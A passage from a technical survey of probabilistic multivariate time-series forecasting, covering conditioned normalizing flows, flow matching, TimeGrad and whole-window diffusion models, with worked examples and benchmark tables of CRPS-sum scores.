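Sampling from MAF is slow because it computes the $D$ series one at a time, each from the ones before it. Real NVP samples all the series in parallel. With five layers, 963 traffic sensors and 24 hours, sampling one path takes 120 sequential coupling-layer evaluations with Real NVP and 115,560 sequential masked-layer evaluations with MAF.

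### Conditioning the flow on the past

A flow for forecasting has to change with the history. *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting via Conditioned Normalizing Flows* (Rasul, Sheikh and colleagues, 2020) combines a flow with a recurrent network. The network updates one hidden state $\mathbf u_t$ from the previous values of all the series and the covariates. The scale and shift networks in every layer of the flow take $\mathbf u_t$ as an extra input. The state doesn't depend on the values at time $t$, so the determinant formula stays the same.

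Training and sampling work as in DeepAR, except that at each forecast step the program draws $D$ noise values, passes them backwards through the flow and feeds the whole resulting vector into the network. The flow creates dependence across series, and the feedback creates dependence over time.

Rasul and colleagues also tried replacing the recurrent network with a transformer, whose encoder reads the history and whose decoder supplies the state for each future step. Over $T$ time steps and $D$ series, the transformer's computation grows as $T^2D$, compared with $TD^2$ for a recurrent network whose state grows with the number of series. The transformer therefore needs less computation when there are more series than time steps. It can also train on all the time steps in parallel, though it still has to sample them in order.

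### What the 2020 experiments found

The first test was a simulated system of pipes. Liquid passes one sensor, splits between two valves with a sensor on each branch, and joins again at a fourth sensor. The two branches share a source, so for fixed valve settings their readings rise and fall together. The trained model reproduced this positive covariance and the delays between sensors. The test is a useful check that the model can learn known dependence, but it is easy because the relationships are linear, so a Gaussian output could have recovered the same covariances. The only evidence is covariance plots, without a score.

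The second test used the six data sets from the GP-Copula study. The table shows the results for GP-Copula, the recurrent model with Real NVP, and the transformer with MAF.

| Data | Series | CRPS-sum: GP-Copula | CRPS-sum: Real NVP | CRPS-sum: MAF | CRPS: GP-Copula | CRPS: MAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 8 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Solar power | 137 | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.301 | 0.371 | 0.368 |
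| Electricity | 370 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Traffic | 963 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.056 | 0.133 | 0.134 |
| Taxi trips | 1,214 | 0.208 | 0.175 | 0.179 | 0.360 | 0.377 |
| Wikipedia views | 2,000 | 0.086 | 0.078 | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.274 |

The transformer with MAF beat GP-Copula on the CRPS-sum for all six data sets but on the ordinary CRPS for only two. The flow may have learned the dependence between series better but the marginals worse, or its errors may cancel in the total, and we can't tell which from these two scores. On exchange rates, the flow's CRPS-sum of 0.005 is about what Koochali and colleagues got by repeating each series' last value. Rasul and colleagues note that univariate methods typically forecast better than multivariate ones, because estimating the correlations between series adds variance.

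This model, TempFlow, later lost its early lead and ranked below GPVar in the TACTiS-2 tests. Madhusudhanan, Klötergens and colleagues (2026) report in *Two-stage Odd Residual Flows for Mean-Preserving Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* that a recurrent Real NVP flow had a worse CRPS than PatchTST with independent Gaussian outputs on ten of 17 tasks. These are marginal scores, so they don't test how well the flow models dependence between series, but they do show that a flexible density doesn't always make up for an older network.

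### Probability in the gap between modes

The shop described earlier sells about 100 units on days when a supplier delivers and almost nothing on other days. Its sales never fall between 25 and 75. A flow can give that range far less probability than a Gaussian does, but it can't make that probability zero. The flow applies a continuous function to Gaussian noise, which covers the whole number line, so it must produce every value between low and high sales.

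To keep the probability between 25 and 75 down to 0.1%, the flow must map that range to a noise interval only 0.0025 wide, so its inverse must have an average slope of about 20,000 on that interval. Networks rarely learn such steep functions, and maximum likelihood only weakly penalizes probability in the gap. Moving 1% of the probability there lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.01.

*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (2019) states the general rule that a flow can match its target perfectly only if the noise and the data occupy regions with the same number of connected pieces. In practice, the flow leaves a thin bridge of density between the modes. *Resampling Base Distributions of Normalizing Flows* (2021) shows such a bridge in a Real NVP model with eight coupling layers. In *Stochastic Normalizing Flows* (2020), the bridge's position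 depended largely on the initial weights and did not change during training, so repeated runs gave very different results. As with DeepAR, a sample from the bridge becomes a false input for the next step.

A mixture of flows avoids the problem most directly. It first picks one of $M$ flows at random, with probabilities $w_m$, and then samples from the chosen one:

$$p(\mathbf y)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,p_m(\mathbf y).$$

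One flow can describe delivery days and another the rest, without placing false probability between the two groups, and the density is still exact. But the modeller has to choose $M$. *Discretely Indexed Flows* (2022) shows a flow that wrongly places probability between two moon-shaped clusters, then develops a related design.

Other remedies reject some draws of the Gaussian noise, so that it has separate modes before the flow transforms it, or insert random steps between the layers. Continuously indexed flows add a random continuous index to each layer and improved on Real NVP, MAF and spline flows in their developers' tests. But their density is an integral over that index, which usually has no closed form, so they lose the exact density that is a flow's main advantage.

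A spline layer replaces the scale and shift with an increasing curve made of several pieces, so even a single layer can produce skewed or heavy-shouldered distributions. With $B$ pieces, it needs $3B-1$ parameters for each value instead of two. The curve is still continuous, so it can narrow a bridge across a gap but not remove it.

### Counts need added noise

Flows for count data need dequantization, the remedy mentioned earlier for spikes of density at whole numbers. The usual version adds uniform noise $u$ between 0 and 1 to each count before training, so that 3 sales become a random number between 3 and 4. The flow's probability for a count $n$ is then its total probability between $n$ and $n+1$. By Jensen's inequality,

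$$\mathbb E_u\big[\log p(n+u)\big]\le\log\int_0^1p(n+u)\,du=\log\Pr(n)\le0.$$

The average log-density is therefore a lower bound on the log-probability of the count, so it cannot exceed zero even if the density has narrow spikes. To forecast counts, the user rounds each draw down.

Rasul and colleagues treated taxi trips and Wikipedia views this way. The method works less well for small counts. If a product sells nothing on 90% of days, the flow has to learn a density of 0.9 between 0 and 1 with a sharp drop at 1. A smooth function blurs the drop, and rounding then turns some of the zeros into sales. For thousands of page views, the blur hardly matters. Rasul and colleagues called modelling ordered discrete data with flows an open problem, and work on it continues. *Stochastic Flow Map for Count Data* (2026) presents flows built for vectors of counts and tests them with 1 to 256 network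 evaluations per draw.

### Likelihood can neglect the mean

Madhusudhanan and colleagues describe another weakness of training by likelihood. For a Gaussian forecast, the gradient of the loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. An error of 10 produces a gradient of 10 if the forecast standard deviation is 1, but only 0.1 if it is 10. A network can lower its loss by widening the forecast where its mean is poor, but this also shrinks the gradient that would improve the mean. Flows have the same problem because they also learn the mean only as a by-product of the density. Most flows also need many samples to compute the mean.

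Madhusudhanan and colleagues propose TORF, which first trains an ordinary point forecaster and freezes it. It then fits a flow to the errors, using only functions for which $f(-u)=-f(u)$. Such functions turn symmetric noise into symmetric errors with mean zero, so the flow can't shift the point forecast. The table shows the CRPS for forecasts of electricity transformer readings 336 steps ahead.

| Training | Gaussian errors | Errors from a flow |
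|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread together | 0.330 | 0.512 |
| Point forecaster first | 0.249 | 0.246 |

Almost all of TORF's improvement comes from training in two stages, and the flow adds about 1%. TORF assumes that errors are independent across series and steps, so its density covers all the values but it isn't a joint forecaster in any useful sense. The paper leaves modeling this dependence to future work.

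### A fixed list of series

The networks in a coupling layer have one input for each series in the first group and outputs for each series in the second, so adding a series, such as a new shop, changes the size of the layers and requires retraining. GP-Copula avoids this problem because it can work with any subset of the series. Getting the density of half the series from a flow generally requires integrating over the other half, and this integral has no simple formula.

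The order of the series also affects which distributions a masked layer can represent, because the first series can't depend on any other. Reordering the values between layers reduces this effect. Missing values are harder to handle because the layer has no number to put in their place. Flows for series with gaps or irregular observation times need different layers.

### Flow matching: learning a velocity

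A continuous flow replaces the stack of layers with gradual motion. A network gives a velocity $v(\mathbf y,\tau)$ for every position and every flow time $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and a sample moves from noise to data by following

$$\frac{d\mathbf y}{d\tau}=v(\mathbf y,\tau).$$

Flow time has nothing to do with calendar time. The sum of log-determinants over layers becomes an integral:

$$\log p(\mathbf y)=\log p_Z(\mathbf z)-\int_0^1\operatorname{tr}\frac{\partial v}{\partial\mathbf y}\,d\tau.$$

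This puts no triangular restriction on the network. But training by likelihood requires solving the differential equation for every example, over and over. Flow matching avoids this by training the velocity directly. It draws noise $\mathbf z$, an outcome $\mathbf y$ and a random time $\tau$, places a point on the straight line between them, and asks the network for the direction of the line:

$$\mathbf y^\tau=(1-\tau)\mathbf z+\tau\mathbf y,\qquad \text{loss}=\big\|v(\mathbf y^\tau,\tau)-(\mathbf y-\mathbf z)\big\|^2.$$

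Suppose the outcome is 3 or −3 with equal probability. Noise of −1 paired with an outcome of 3 passes through 0 at $\tau=0.25$ at velocity 4. Noise of 1 paired with −3 passes through the same point at the same time at velocity −4. The two pairs are equally likely, so the network learns the average velocity, which is 0. These averaged velocities carry the noise distribution to the data distribution, even though the samples no longer follow the original straight lines.

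The example also shows why samplers need several steps, each of which requires another run of the network. At $\tau=0$ the average velocity from a noise value $z$ is $0-z$, because the mean outcome is 0. A solver that takes one full step therefore moves every draw to 0 and loses all the uncertainty. With two half-steps, a draw that starts at 1 first moves to 0.5 and then to 2.99, close to a real outcome.

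A draw that starts at exactly 0 stays there, and with a learned, smooth velocity, nearby draws may also end up between the modes. So continuous flows have the same bridges between modes. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) adds that separating the modes requires velocities that change very abruptly, which makes the equation slow and unstable to solve. For such data, it recommends networks that output a mixture of simple distributions.

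### Autoregressive flow matching

*Probabilistic Forecasting via Autoregressive Flow Matching* (El-Gazzar and van Gerven, 2025) replaces the layered flow in this kind of forecaster with a learned velocity. Its model, FlowTime, encodes a window of recent values with a recurrent network, draws noise for all the series, and turns that noise into the next time step by solving the differential equation the velocity defines. It then appends the result to the window and repeats the process.

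El-Gazzar and van Gerven first simulated five noisy dynamical systems and compared FlowTime with a flow-matching model that generates the whole horizon at once. FlowTime had the better CRPS on four systems within the horizon used for training, and on three when the forecasts ran beyond it. They call this a direct test of FlowTime's step-by-step design, but the two models also used different networks and noise.

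On real data, FlowTime had the best CRPS of nine methods on electricity and on solar power, where it scored 0.284 against 0.343 for the next best, TSFlow. TSFlow was better on traffic and Wikipedia, and classical exponential smoothing was slightly better on exchange rates. These marginal scores don't measure dependence. El-Gazzar and van Gerven also acknowledge the computation required to sample in sequence, since a horizon of 24 steps requires solving the equation 24 times.

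### Successors in 2026

*ProtoFlow* does better by generating the whole horizon at once in a compressed form. An autoencoder learns to represent the future of all the series as a short sequence of vectors, each taken from a list of typical patterns called prototypes. Flow matching then starts from randomly chosen prototypes with a little added noise, instead of pure Gaussian noise, and moves them towards a sequence that fits the history. A decoder turns the result into values, but it isn't invertible, so the model no longer has an exact density for the data.

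The table gives the CRPS-sum for a horizon of 96 steps.

| Data | TimeGrad | FlowTime | TSFlow | ProtoFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Solar power | 0.347 | 0.328 | 0.299 | 0.284 |
| Traffic | 0.046 | 0.069 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| Taxi trips | 0.369 | 0.474 | 0.212 | 0.157 |
| Wikipedia views | 0.109 | 0.135 | 0.103 | 0.092 |

FlowTime comes last on four of the five datasets, behind even the older diffusion model TimeGrad. ProtoFlow needs only three solver steps for the whole horizon, or five on Wikipedia, compared with 16 for TSFlow. It samples 3.7 to 3.9 times as fast as TSFlow but takes 4 to 7.5 times as much memory to train. The prototypes mainly reduce the number of steps. A version that started from Gaussian noise needed 10 to 50 steps and had an average CRPS-sum of 0.123, compared with 0.116 for ProtoFlow.

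ProtoFlow's scores are all computed on the total over the series, so they don't measure how well it forecasts individual series. Beating TSFlow is also little evidence that it models dependence between series well, because TSFlow treats each series separately, as *MercerFlow* (2026) explains. *MercerFlow* also treats each series separately.

*Deterministic Prediction as Global Velocity* (Hu, Han and Liu, 2026) tests dependence more directly. Its model, DV-Flow, adds a point forecast to the learned velocity, so the rest of the network only has to supply what the point forecast misses. In a controlled comparison on six data sets, this gave a lower CRPS-sum than fitting a flow to the forecast's errors or centring the starting noise on the forecast. On traffic, it scored 0.039, compared with 0.060 for fitting the errors and 0.056 for centring the noise.

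Hu and colleagues also compute the correlation between each pair of series within every sample path and use the CRPS to score these correlations against the observed one. DV-Flow scored 0.626 on 486 US stocks, against 0.738 for the next best model. The diffusion model TSDiff scored better than DV-Flow on electricity and traffic. DV-Flow used 150 inference steps in the evaluation, far more than ProtoFlow's three.

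Adding a flow to a point forecaster can also make it worse. *Flowz* (2026) fits flow matching to the errors of simple stock-price forecasts. At 160 steps ahead, this reduced the CRPS of an exponentially weighted average from 64.8 to 40.9, but raised the CRPS of ARIMA, a classical autoregressive method, from 18.3 to 22.9. The CRPS of plain ARIMA was still less than half that of the improved average.

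## TimeGrad: denoising diffusion at each time step

Every layer of a normalizing flow must be invertible and have a Jacobian determinant that is quick to compute. Denoising diffusion has neither requirement, because a fixed procedure adds the noise and the network only learns to remove it. TimeGrad, which Rasul and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a diffusion model for the distribution at each time step, where earlier autoregressive forecasters used a Gaussian or a flow.

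### Adding the noise

Let $\mathbf y^0$ be the observed values of all $D$ series at one time step. The superscript counts noising steps and has nothing to do with calendar time. Each of the $K$ noising steps shrinks the values slightly and adds fresh Gaussian noise $\boldsymbol\eta^k$:

$$\mathbf y^k=\sqrt{1-\beta_k}\,\mathbf y^{k-1}+\sqrt{\beta_k}\,\boldsymbol\eta^k.$$

The modeller fixes each $\beta_k$ between 0 and 1 in advance, so this half of the method involves no learning. The shrinking stops the variance from growing. If the data have variance 1, so does every noisy version.

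A sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so the program can jump to any noise level without passing through the ones before it. Writing $\bar\alpha_k$ for the product of $1-\beta_j$ over the first $k$ steps,

$$\mathbf y^k=a_k\,\mathbf y^0+b_k\,\boldsymbol\epsilon,\qquad a_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k},\quad b_k=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k},$$

where $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. We can call $a_k$ the signal share and $b_k$ the noise share, and their squares add up to 1. TimeGrad uses 100 steps, with $\beta_k$ rising in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.1. The signal share is then 0.60 after 45 steps and 0.075 after all 100.

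### Learning to guess the noise

For each training example, the program picks a noise level $k$ at random, draws $\boldsymbol\epsilon$, mixes it into the data and asks a network $\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta$ to guess what it added. The loss is the squared error of the guess:

$$\big\|\boldsymbol\epsilon-\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf y^k,k)\big\|^2.$$

Take a single series with a signal share of 0.6 and a noise share of 0.8. If the true value is 2 and the noise is −0.5, the noisy value is $0.6\times2+0.8\times(-0.5)=0.8$. Suppose the network guesses −0.4, for a loss of 0.01. Its guess about the noise is also a guess about the clean value:

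$$\hat y^0=\frac{y^k-b_k\,\epsilon_\theta}{a_k}=\frac{0.8+0.8\times0.4}{0.6}\approx1.87.$$

Here an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.13 in the clean value. At step 100, where almost everything is noise, the same error in the noise would become an error of 1.3.

It may seem odd that a squared error can teach a network a whole distribution. The link is a bound on the likelihood. The model's density for $\mathbf y^0$ is an integral over all the noisy versions that could have led to it, and Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the negative log of that integral. The bound splits into terms, nearly all of which compare two Gaussian distributions for $\mathbf y^{k-1}$. One is the exact distribution given both the noisy $\mathbf y^k$ and the clean $\mathbf y^0$, which has a simple formula because the noising procedure is fixed. The other is the model's, which has only $\mathbf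 y^k$ to go on. If both have variance $\sigma_k^2$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them depends only on the distance between their means, and it works out as

$$w_k\,\big\|\boldsymbol\epsilon-\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf y^k,k)\big\|^2,\qquad w_k=\frac{\beta_k^2}{2\sigma_k^2(1-\beta_k)(1-\bar\alpha_k)}.$$

TimeGrad's loss omits the weight $w_k$, so training minimizes a reweighted version of the bound. With TimeGrad's noise schedule, the weight would be about 5.6 at step 2 and 0.06 at step 100, so omitting it makes noisier inputs count more in the loss relative to nearly clean ones.

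### Turning noise into a sample

Sampling begins with pure noise, $\mathbf y^K$, and works back to $\mathbf y^0$ with

$$\mathbf y^{k-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_k}}\Big(\mathbf y^k-\frac{\beta_k}{b_k}\,\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf y^k,k)\Big)+\sigma_k\mathbf z,\qquad \sigma_k^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{k-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\beta_k.$$

The vector $\mathbf z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, which the program omits at the last step. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) interprets this formula as first predicting the clean value and then drawing a slightly less noisy value consistent with that prediction.

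The shares of 0.6 and 0.8 are almost exactly those at step 45 of TimeGrad's schedule, where $\beta_k$ is 0.0445. Given a noisy value of 0.8 and a noise estimate of −0.4, the program draws the next value from a Gaussian with mean 0.84 and standard deviation 0.21. The value therefore moves only slightly from 0.8, even though the current estimate of the clean value is 1.87.

The steps are small because each guess of the clean value is an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose the clean value is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noisy value equals what an outcome of 1 would give without noise. At a signal share of 0.075, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is about 0.006, almost halfway between the two outcomes. It rises to 0.51 at a share of 0.6 and to above 0.99 at 0.9. A single jump from pure noise would therefore end near 0, as it would with a flow-matching solver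 that takes one full step. With small steps, the random draws move the value toward one of the outcomes, and later guesses settle on that outcome.

Rasul and colleagues argue that diffusion therefore avoids the spurious probability mass that normalizing flows place between modes. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

### How TimeGrad draws a path

In TimeGrad, the noise network has a third input, the hidden state $\mathbf u_t$ of a recurrent network that has read everything before time $t$. The full guess is $\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf y_t^k,\mathbf u_t,k)$. The program draws one path as follows:

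1. Divide each series by its average over the history, and run the recurrent network through the history. The state is a list of just 40 numbers, however many series there are.
2. Draw $D$ independent Gaussian numbers.
3. Apply the reverse formula $K$ times with the same state, which gives the values of all $D$ series for the next time step.
4. Feed these values and the next covariates into the recurrent network, and repeat from step 2 until the end of the horizon. Then multiply each series by its average.

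Training takes much less computation than sampling. During training, the recurrent network receives observed past values, as in DeepAR, and each time step needs only one noise level and one call to the noise network. During forecasting, TimeGrad feeds its samples back into the recurrent network, so errors can accumulate, as they can in DeepAR.

### Dependence from independent noise

The noise in this procedure is independent across series at the start and at every later step. The dependence between series comes from the network, because its output for one series depends on the noisy values of the others.

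For example, if two standardized series have a correlation of 0.8 given the history, and the signal share is 0.6, the best guess for the clean value of the first series is 0.50 times its own noisy value plus 0.33 times the other's. If the noisy values are 0 and 1, the guess for the first series is 0.33, whereas it would be 0 if the series were independent. Each reverse step thus pulls the pair towards combinations that are common in the data, and after many steps the draws have the right correlation. The noise guess divided by $-b_k$ estimates the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, hence the name TimeGrad.

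TimeGrad does not restrict the dependence between series to a covariance matrix or a few shared factors, but in practice the design of its noise network imposes limits. The network, adapted from audio models, treats the $D$ values as points on a line and passes filters of width three along it. Neighbouring points in a sound wave are closely related, but neighbouring columns in a table of traffic sensors may be unrelated. Rasul and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the series is arbitrary and that neighbours can differ greatly in scale. Shuffling the columns and retraining would produce a different model.

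In one call, the network's eight blocks let the output for each series depend on about 12 columns on either side. Influence from more distant columns takes several calls to arrive. The 100 calls are enough for this, even with 2,000 series, but correlations between distant columns are probably harder to learn than those between neighbors. When the relationships between series are known, for example from a road map, Rasul and colleagues suggest using a graph network instead.

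### What the 2021 experiments found

The tests used the same six data sets as the GP-Copula study, with 100 sampled paths per forecast. The table compares TimeGrad's CRPS-sum with that of a linear vector autoregression, which predicts each series from the past values of all the series, and with that of the best earlier neural model, the transformer with a masked autoregressive flow. The last column gives the spread of TimeGrad's CRPS-sum over ten training runs.

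| Data | Series | Vector autoregression | Transformer with flow | TimeGrad | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Solar power | 137 | 0.83 | 0.301 | 0.287 | 0.02 |
| Electricity | 370 | 0.039 | 0.0207 | 0.0206 | 0.001 |
| Traffic | 963 | 0.29 | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.006 |
| Taxi trips | 1,214 | – | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.02 |
| Wikipedia views | 2,000 | – | 0.063 | 0.0485 | 0.002 |

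TimeGrad came first on five of the six data sets. Its leads on solar power and electricity were smaller than the spread between runs, so these are effectively ties. On the three largest data sets, it lowered the score by 21% to 36%, a real improvement by this measure. On exchange rates, the linear model tied for first with the flow and a classical exponential smoothing model.

The published table contains only the CRPS-sum, which has the weaknesses described earlier. TimeGrad also lost its lead, ranking below the simpler GPVar in the TACTiS-2 tests.

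### How many steps, and what they cost

Rasul and colleagues varied the number of diffusion steps $K$ from 2 to 256 on the electricity data, training a new model for each value. CRPS-sum was best at about 100 steps and almost as good at about 10. Using more than 100 steps didn't improve it. They report similar behaviour on the other data sets.

Ten steps is surprisingly few, particularly since the paper reports keeping all other settings unchanged. If those settings include the end points of the noise schedule, the ten-step version still had a signal share of 0.77 at its noisiest level, yet its sampler started from pure noise. A likely explanation is that the hidden state already determines most of the answer. Given the past, the next hour's electricity use varies far less than the set of all possible images, so the denoising is easier.

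The electricity data may also be an easy test of a short chain. The filters treat the line of series as a circle, so no two of the 370 series are more than 185 columns apart, and ten calls are enough to link any pair. Among 2,000 series, any two more than about 240 columns apart would have independent draws at the first forecast step, given the history. The CRPS-sum, which Rasul and colleagues also used here, might not reveal this missing dependence.

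Sampling a path takes $K\times H$ network calls in sequence, or 2,400 calls with 100 denoising steps and a horizon of 24. DeepAR needs 24 calls for the same horizon, and it was about 80 times as fast in timings by Besher and colleagues. El-Gazzar and van Gerven measured 850 milliseconds per forecast for TimeGrad, 180 milliseconds for their autoregressive model FlowTime, and 45 milliseconds for TSFlow, which generates the whole horizon at once.

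The delay is harmless for a daily forecast but matters to someone who must update the forecast every minute or needs thousands of paths. The delay grows with the horizon, and *Effective Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Fourier Adaptive Noise-Separated Diffusion* (2025) describes TimeGrad as effective over short horizons but inefficient over long ones.

### Samples without a density

TimeGrad's exact density can't be computed because the integral that defines it is too large. With 963 traffic sensors and 100 noising steps, the integral runs over 96,300 variables for a single time step. The bound can be estimated by sampling, provided the weights $w_k$ are restored. Someone judging how unusual this morning's traffic was must use that bound or count sampled paths.

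Giving up the density has one small advantage for count data. The training loss, a squared error on the predicted noise, can't be lowered without limit by placing narrow spikes on whole numbers, as a flow's loss can. Rasul and colleagues note that diffusion models don't need the noise that must be added to counts before training a flow. The user still has to round the samples to get whole numbers, as with flows.

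### Faster samplers

The cheapest remedy is to keep the trained network and skip steps. The standard method, called DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), combines the current guesses at the clean value and the noise in the proportions of any earlier level $j$:

$$\mathbf y^{j}=a_j\,\hat{\mathbf y}^0+b_j\,\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta.$$

In the worked example, a jump from a signal share of 0.6 to 0.8 gives $0.8\times1.87+0.6\times(-0.4)\approx1.25$. In this form the sampler adds no new noise, so all the randomness comes from the starting point. Ten jumps per time step would cut TimeGrad's 2,400 calls to 240. Other samplers, such as DPM-Solver, use higher-order approximations to follow the path more accurately.

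The survey *Diffusion Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes DDIM as reaching equivalent quality with far fewer steps. *Accelerating Inference in Diffusion and Flow-Matching Models* (2026) reports good results for DPM-Solver with 10 to 20 calls, but on small images. Rasul and colleagues mentioned DDIM as a possible improvement but didn't test it.

The tests on forecasts used other diffusion models, and their results vary more. For short-range rain forecasts, *FlowCast* (2025) found that a diffusion model with DDIM needed 20 to 50 steps for its best scores and got much worse below 10, while flow matching came close to its best in 3 to 10 steps. Each step added 2.4 seconds to a forecast with eight sample paths.

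*StrideDiffusion* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2026) chooses the size of each jump during sampling and needs no retraining. It measures how strongly fast and slow fluctuations in the series are still changing, and takes long jumps once only the slow ones remain. On four data sets and horizons of 6 to 36 steps, the squared error was about the same as with the full loop in most cases, and sampling was 5 to 10 times as fast on average. Squared error does not show whether the faster sampling preserved the spread of the forecasts.

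That omission matters because extra denoising steps can make point forecasts worse, as Nguyen-Cong, Tran and Kieu (2026) found in *When Denoising Hurts*. On electricity transformer readings, increasing the sampling steps from 10 to 1,000 raised the squared error from 0.395 to 0.644 and the computing time from about one minute to 86. They propose stopping partway and returning the current estimate of the clean value, which reduced the error to about 0.35 regardless of the number of steps.

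But Nguyen-Cong and colleagues found that early stopping worsened the CRPS on all six data sets where they compared it, for example from 0.176 to 0.209 on electricity consumption. They attribute the full sampler's better scores to its wider spread, not to more accurate predictions. A probabilistic forecast is meant to represent that spread, though, and a clean guess made at a high noise level averages over possible outcomes, so early stopping can be expected to narrow the forecast. That makes it a sensible choice for point forecasts but a poor one when the tails matter.

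The most ambitious methods aim for a single network call per time step. One approach, consistency distillation, trains a second network to map any point on a denoising path directly to its end. *StocBench* (2026) includes one-call and two-call versions in a benchmark of forecasts for random dynamics. Another approach learns a flow's average velocity over an interval instead of its velocity at each moment. *Autoregressive One-Step Generative Modeling for Dynamical System Forecasting* (2026) applies this at each time step, which would reduce a 24-step path to about 24 calls, as few as DeepAR. *CoGenCast* (2026), an autoregressive flow model, had the best or nearly the best accuracy with one call, and two or three calls added little. Good accuracy alone doesn't prove that a one-call sampler has kept the uncertainty, because one step of an ordinary flow can move every draw to the mean.

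None of the results reported for these faster samplers measures the dependence between series. A user can easily check whether a faster sampler preserves this dependence by drawing paths from the same trained model with the full and shortened loops and comparing the spread of the totals across series.

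## Diffusion models that generate the whole forecast window

TimeGrad runs a full denoising chain for one time step and feeds the result into its recurrent network before moving to the next. A diffusion model can instead treat all $D\times H$ future values as a single array. Training adds noise to the whole array and fits a network to remove it. Sampling starts from an array of noise and, after $K$ denoising steps, gives a complete path for every series.

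Whole-window models don't feed sampled values back in as if they had been observed, so a bad draw for the first hour can't affect later hours in that way. The number of sequential network calls also doesn't grow with the horizon. With 100 denoising steps and 192 forecast steps, TimeGrad needs 19,200 calls, while a whole-window model needs 100 larger ones. But the network has to learn a joint distribution over 26,304 values to forecast 137 solar plants over 192 steps. Most of these models can also forecast only the horizon used in training.

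### Conditioning the network or guiding it

Most whole-window models give the history to the denoising network as an extra input. TimeDiff (2023) also gives the network a rough linear forecast of the window. During training, it mixes parts of the true future into this input, a technique called future mixup. According to *Conditionally Whitened Generative Models for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, the aim is to reduce mismatches where the generated values meet the history.

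TSDiff, also from 2023, leaves the history out of training. It learns the distribution of whole windows of a single series, past and future together, and uses the observed past only when it forecasts. Zhang, Ni and Fan (2026), in *DynG-Diff*, set out how this guidance works. If $\mathbf y^k$ is the noisy window and $\mathbf y_{\text{obs}}$ the observed past, Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla\log p(\mathbf y^k\mid\mathbf y_{\text{obs}})=\nabla\log p(\mathbf y^k)+\nabla\log p(\mathbf y_{\text{obs}}\mid\mathbf y^k).$$

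The trained network supplies the first term, since its noise guess divided by $-b_k$ estimates that gradient. For the second, the program takes the current guess at the clean window, $\hat{\mathbf y}^0$, and measures how well its past part matches the observations. It then adjusts the noise guess to

$$\hat{\boldsymbol\epsilon}=\boldsymbol\epsilon_\theta(\mathbf y^k,k)-\gamma\,b_k\,\nabla_{\mathbf y^k}\log p(\mathbf y_{\text{obs}}\mid\hat{\mathbf y}^0),$$

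where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the guidance.

For example, a window might have one past and one future value, with a correlation of 0.8 between them and a signal share of 0.6. As in the TimeGrad example, the best guess for the clean past value is 0.50 times its own noisy value plus 0.33 times the noisy future value. If both noisy values are 0 and the observed past value is 1, the guess is 1 too low. With a Gaussian error of variance 1, the gradient is 0.50 for the past value and 0.33 for the future value. The guidance therefore raises the future value too, because the network uses it to reconstruct the past.

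One unconditional model can handle different forecasting tasks without retraining. But the calculation uses a single estimate of the clean window instead of accounting for all the clean windows that could have produced the noisy one, so the samples follow the conditional distribution only approximately. The user also has to choose $\gamma$. DynG-Diff extends the method to many series and replaces $\gamma$ with weights that a small network computes for each series at each noise level, so that unreliable series have less influence.

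Another model's forecasts can also guide TSDiff. Omari, Khoury and Schuster (2026), in *Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting*, keep TSDiff's weights frozen and train an add-on network that uses quantiles from DeepAR or a transformer to adjust every block of the denoiser. The CRPS fell on all eight of their data sets. It went from 0.034 to 0.022 on the hourly series of the M4 forecasting competition, but only from 0.099 to 0.097 on traffic. Simpler ways of adding the quantiles, such as appending them to the denoiser's input, helped on only four data sets each. The quantiles contain no information about dependence between steps, so that must still come from TSDiff, and the CRPS doesn't measure whether the guidance preserves it.

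Wyrod, Chattopadhyay and Venturi (2025), in *Generative forecasting with joint probability models*, instead condition on past observations by selecting from generated samples. They train a generative model on short windows of consecutive states and sample many windows from it. To forecast, they find the window whose earlier states best match the latest observations and take its final state as the next value. They then append that value to the history and search again, so this method does feed its forecasts back. On two chaotic systems, they report better short-term forecasts and long-run statistics than next-step models.

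Matching works when the states lie near a low-dimensional surface, as in the three-variable Lorenz system, one of the two systems they tested. Otherwise, the share of windows that match falls quickly as the number of observed values grows. If four independent standard Gaussian values must all fall within 0.1 of observations at their means, about one window in 25,000 qualifies. With ten values, about one in 100 billion does.

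### Where the noise starts

A model can also use the history to choose the starting noise. Let $\boldsymbol\mu$ be an ordinary forecast of the window's mean, and let $\mathbf A$ be a matrix with $\mathbf A\mathbf A^\top=\boldsymbol\Sigma$, the covariance of the starting noise. The noising formula becomes

$$\mathbf y^k=a_k\,\mathbf y^0+(1-a_k)\,\boldsymbol\mu+b_k\,\mathbf A\boldsymbol\epsilon,$$

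and sampling starts from a Gaussian with mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma$. Subtracting $\boldsymbol\mu$ and multiplying by $\mathbf A^{-1}$ turns this back into ordinary diffusion, applied to the standardized forecast errors. So a model that noises the data towards a forecast and a model that denoises the forecast's errors differ less than they seem to.

| Model | How the history enters | Centre of the starting noise | Covariance of the starting noise |
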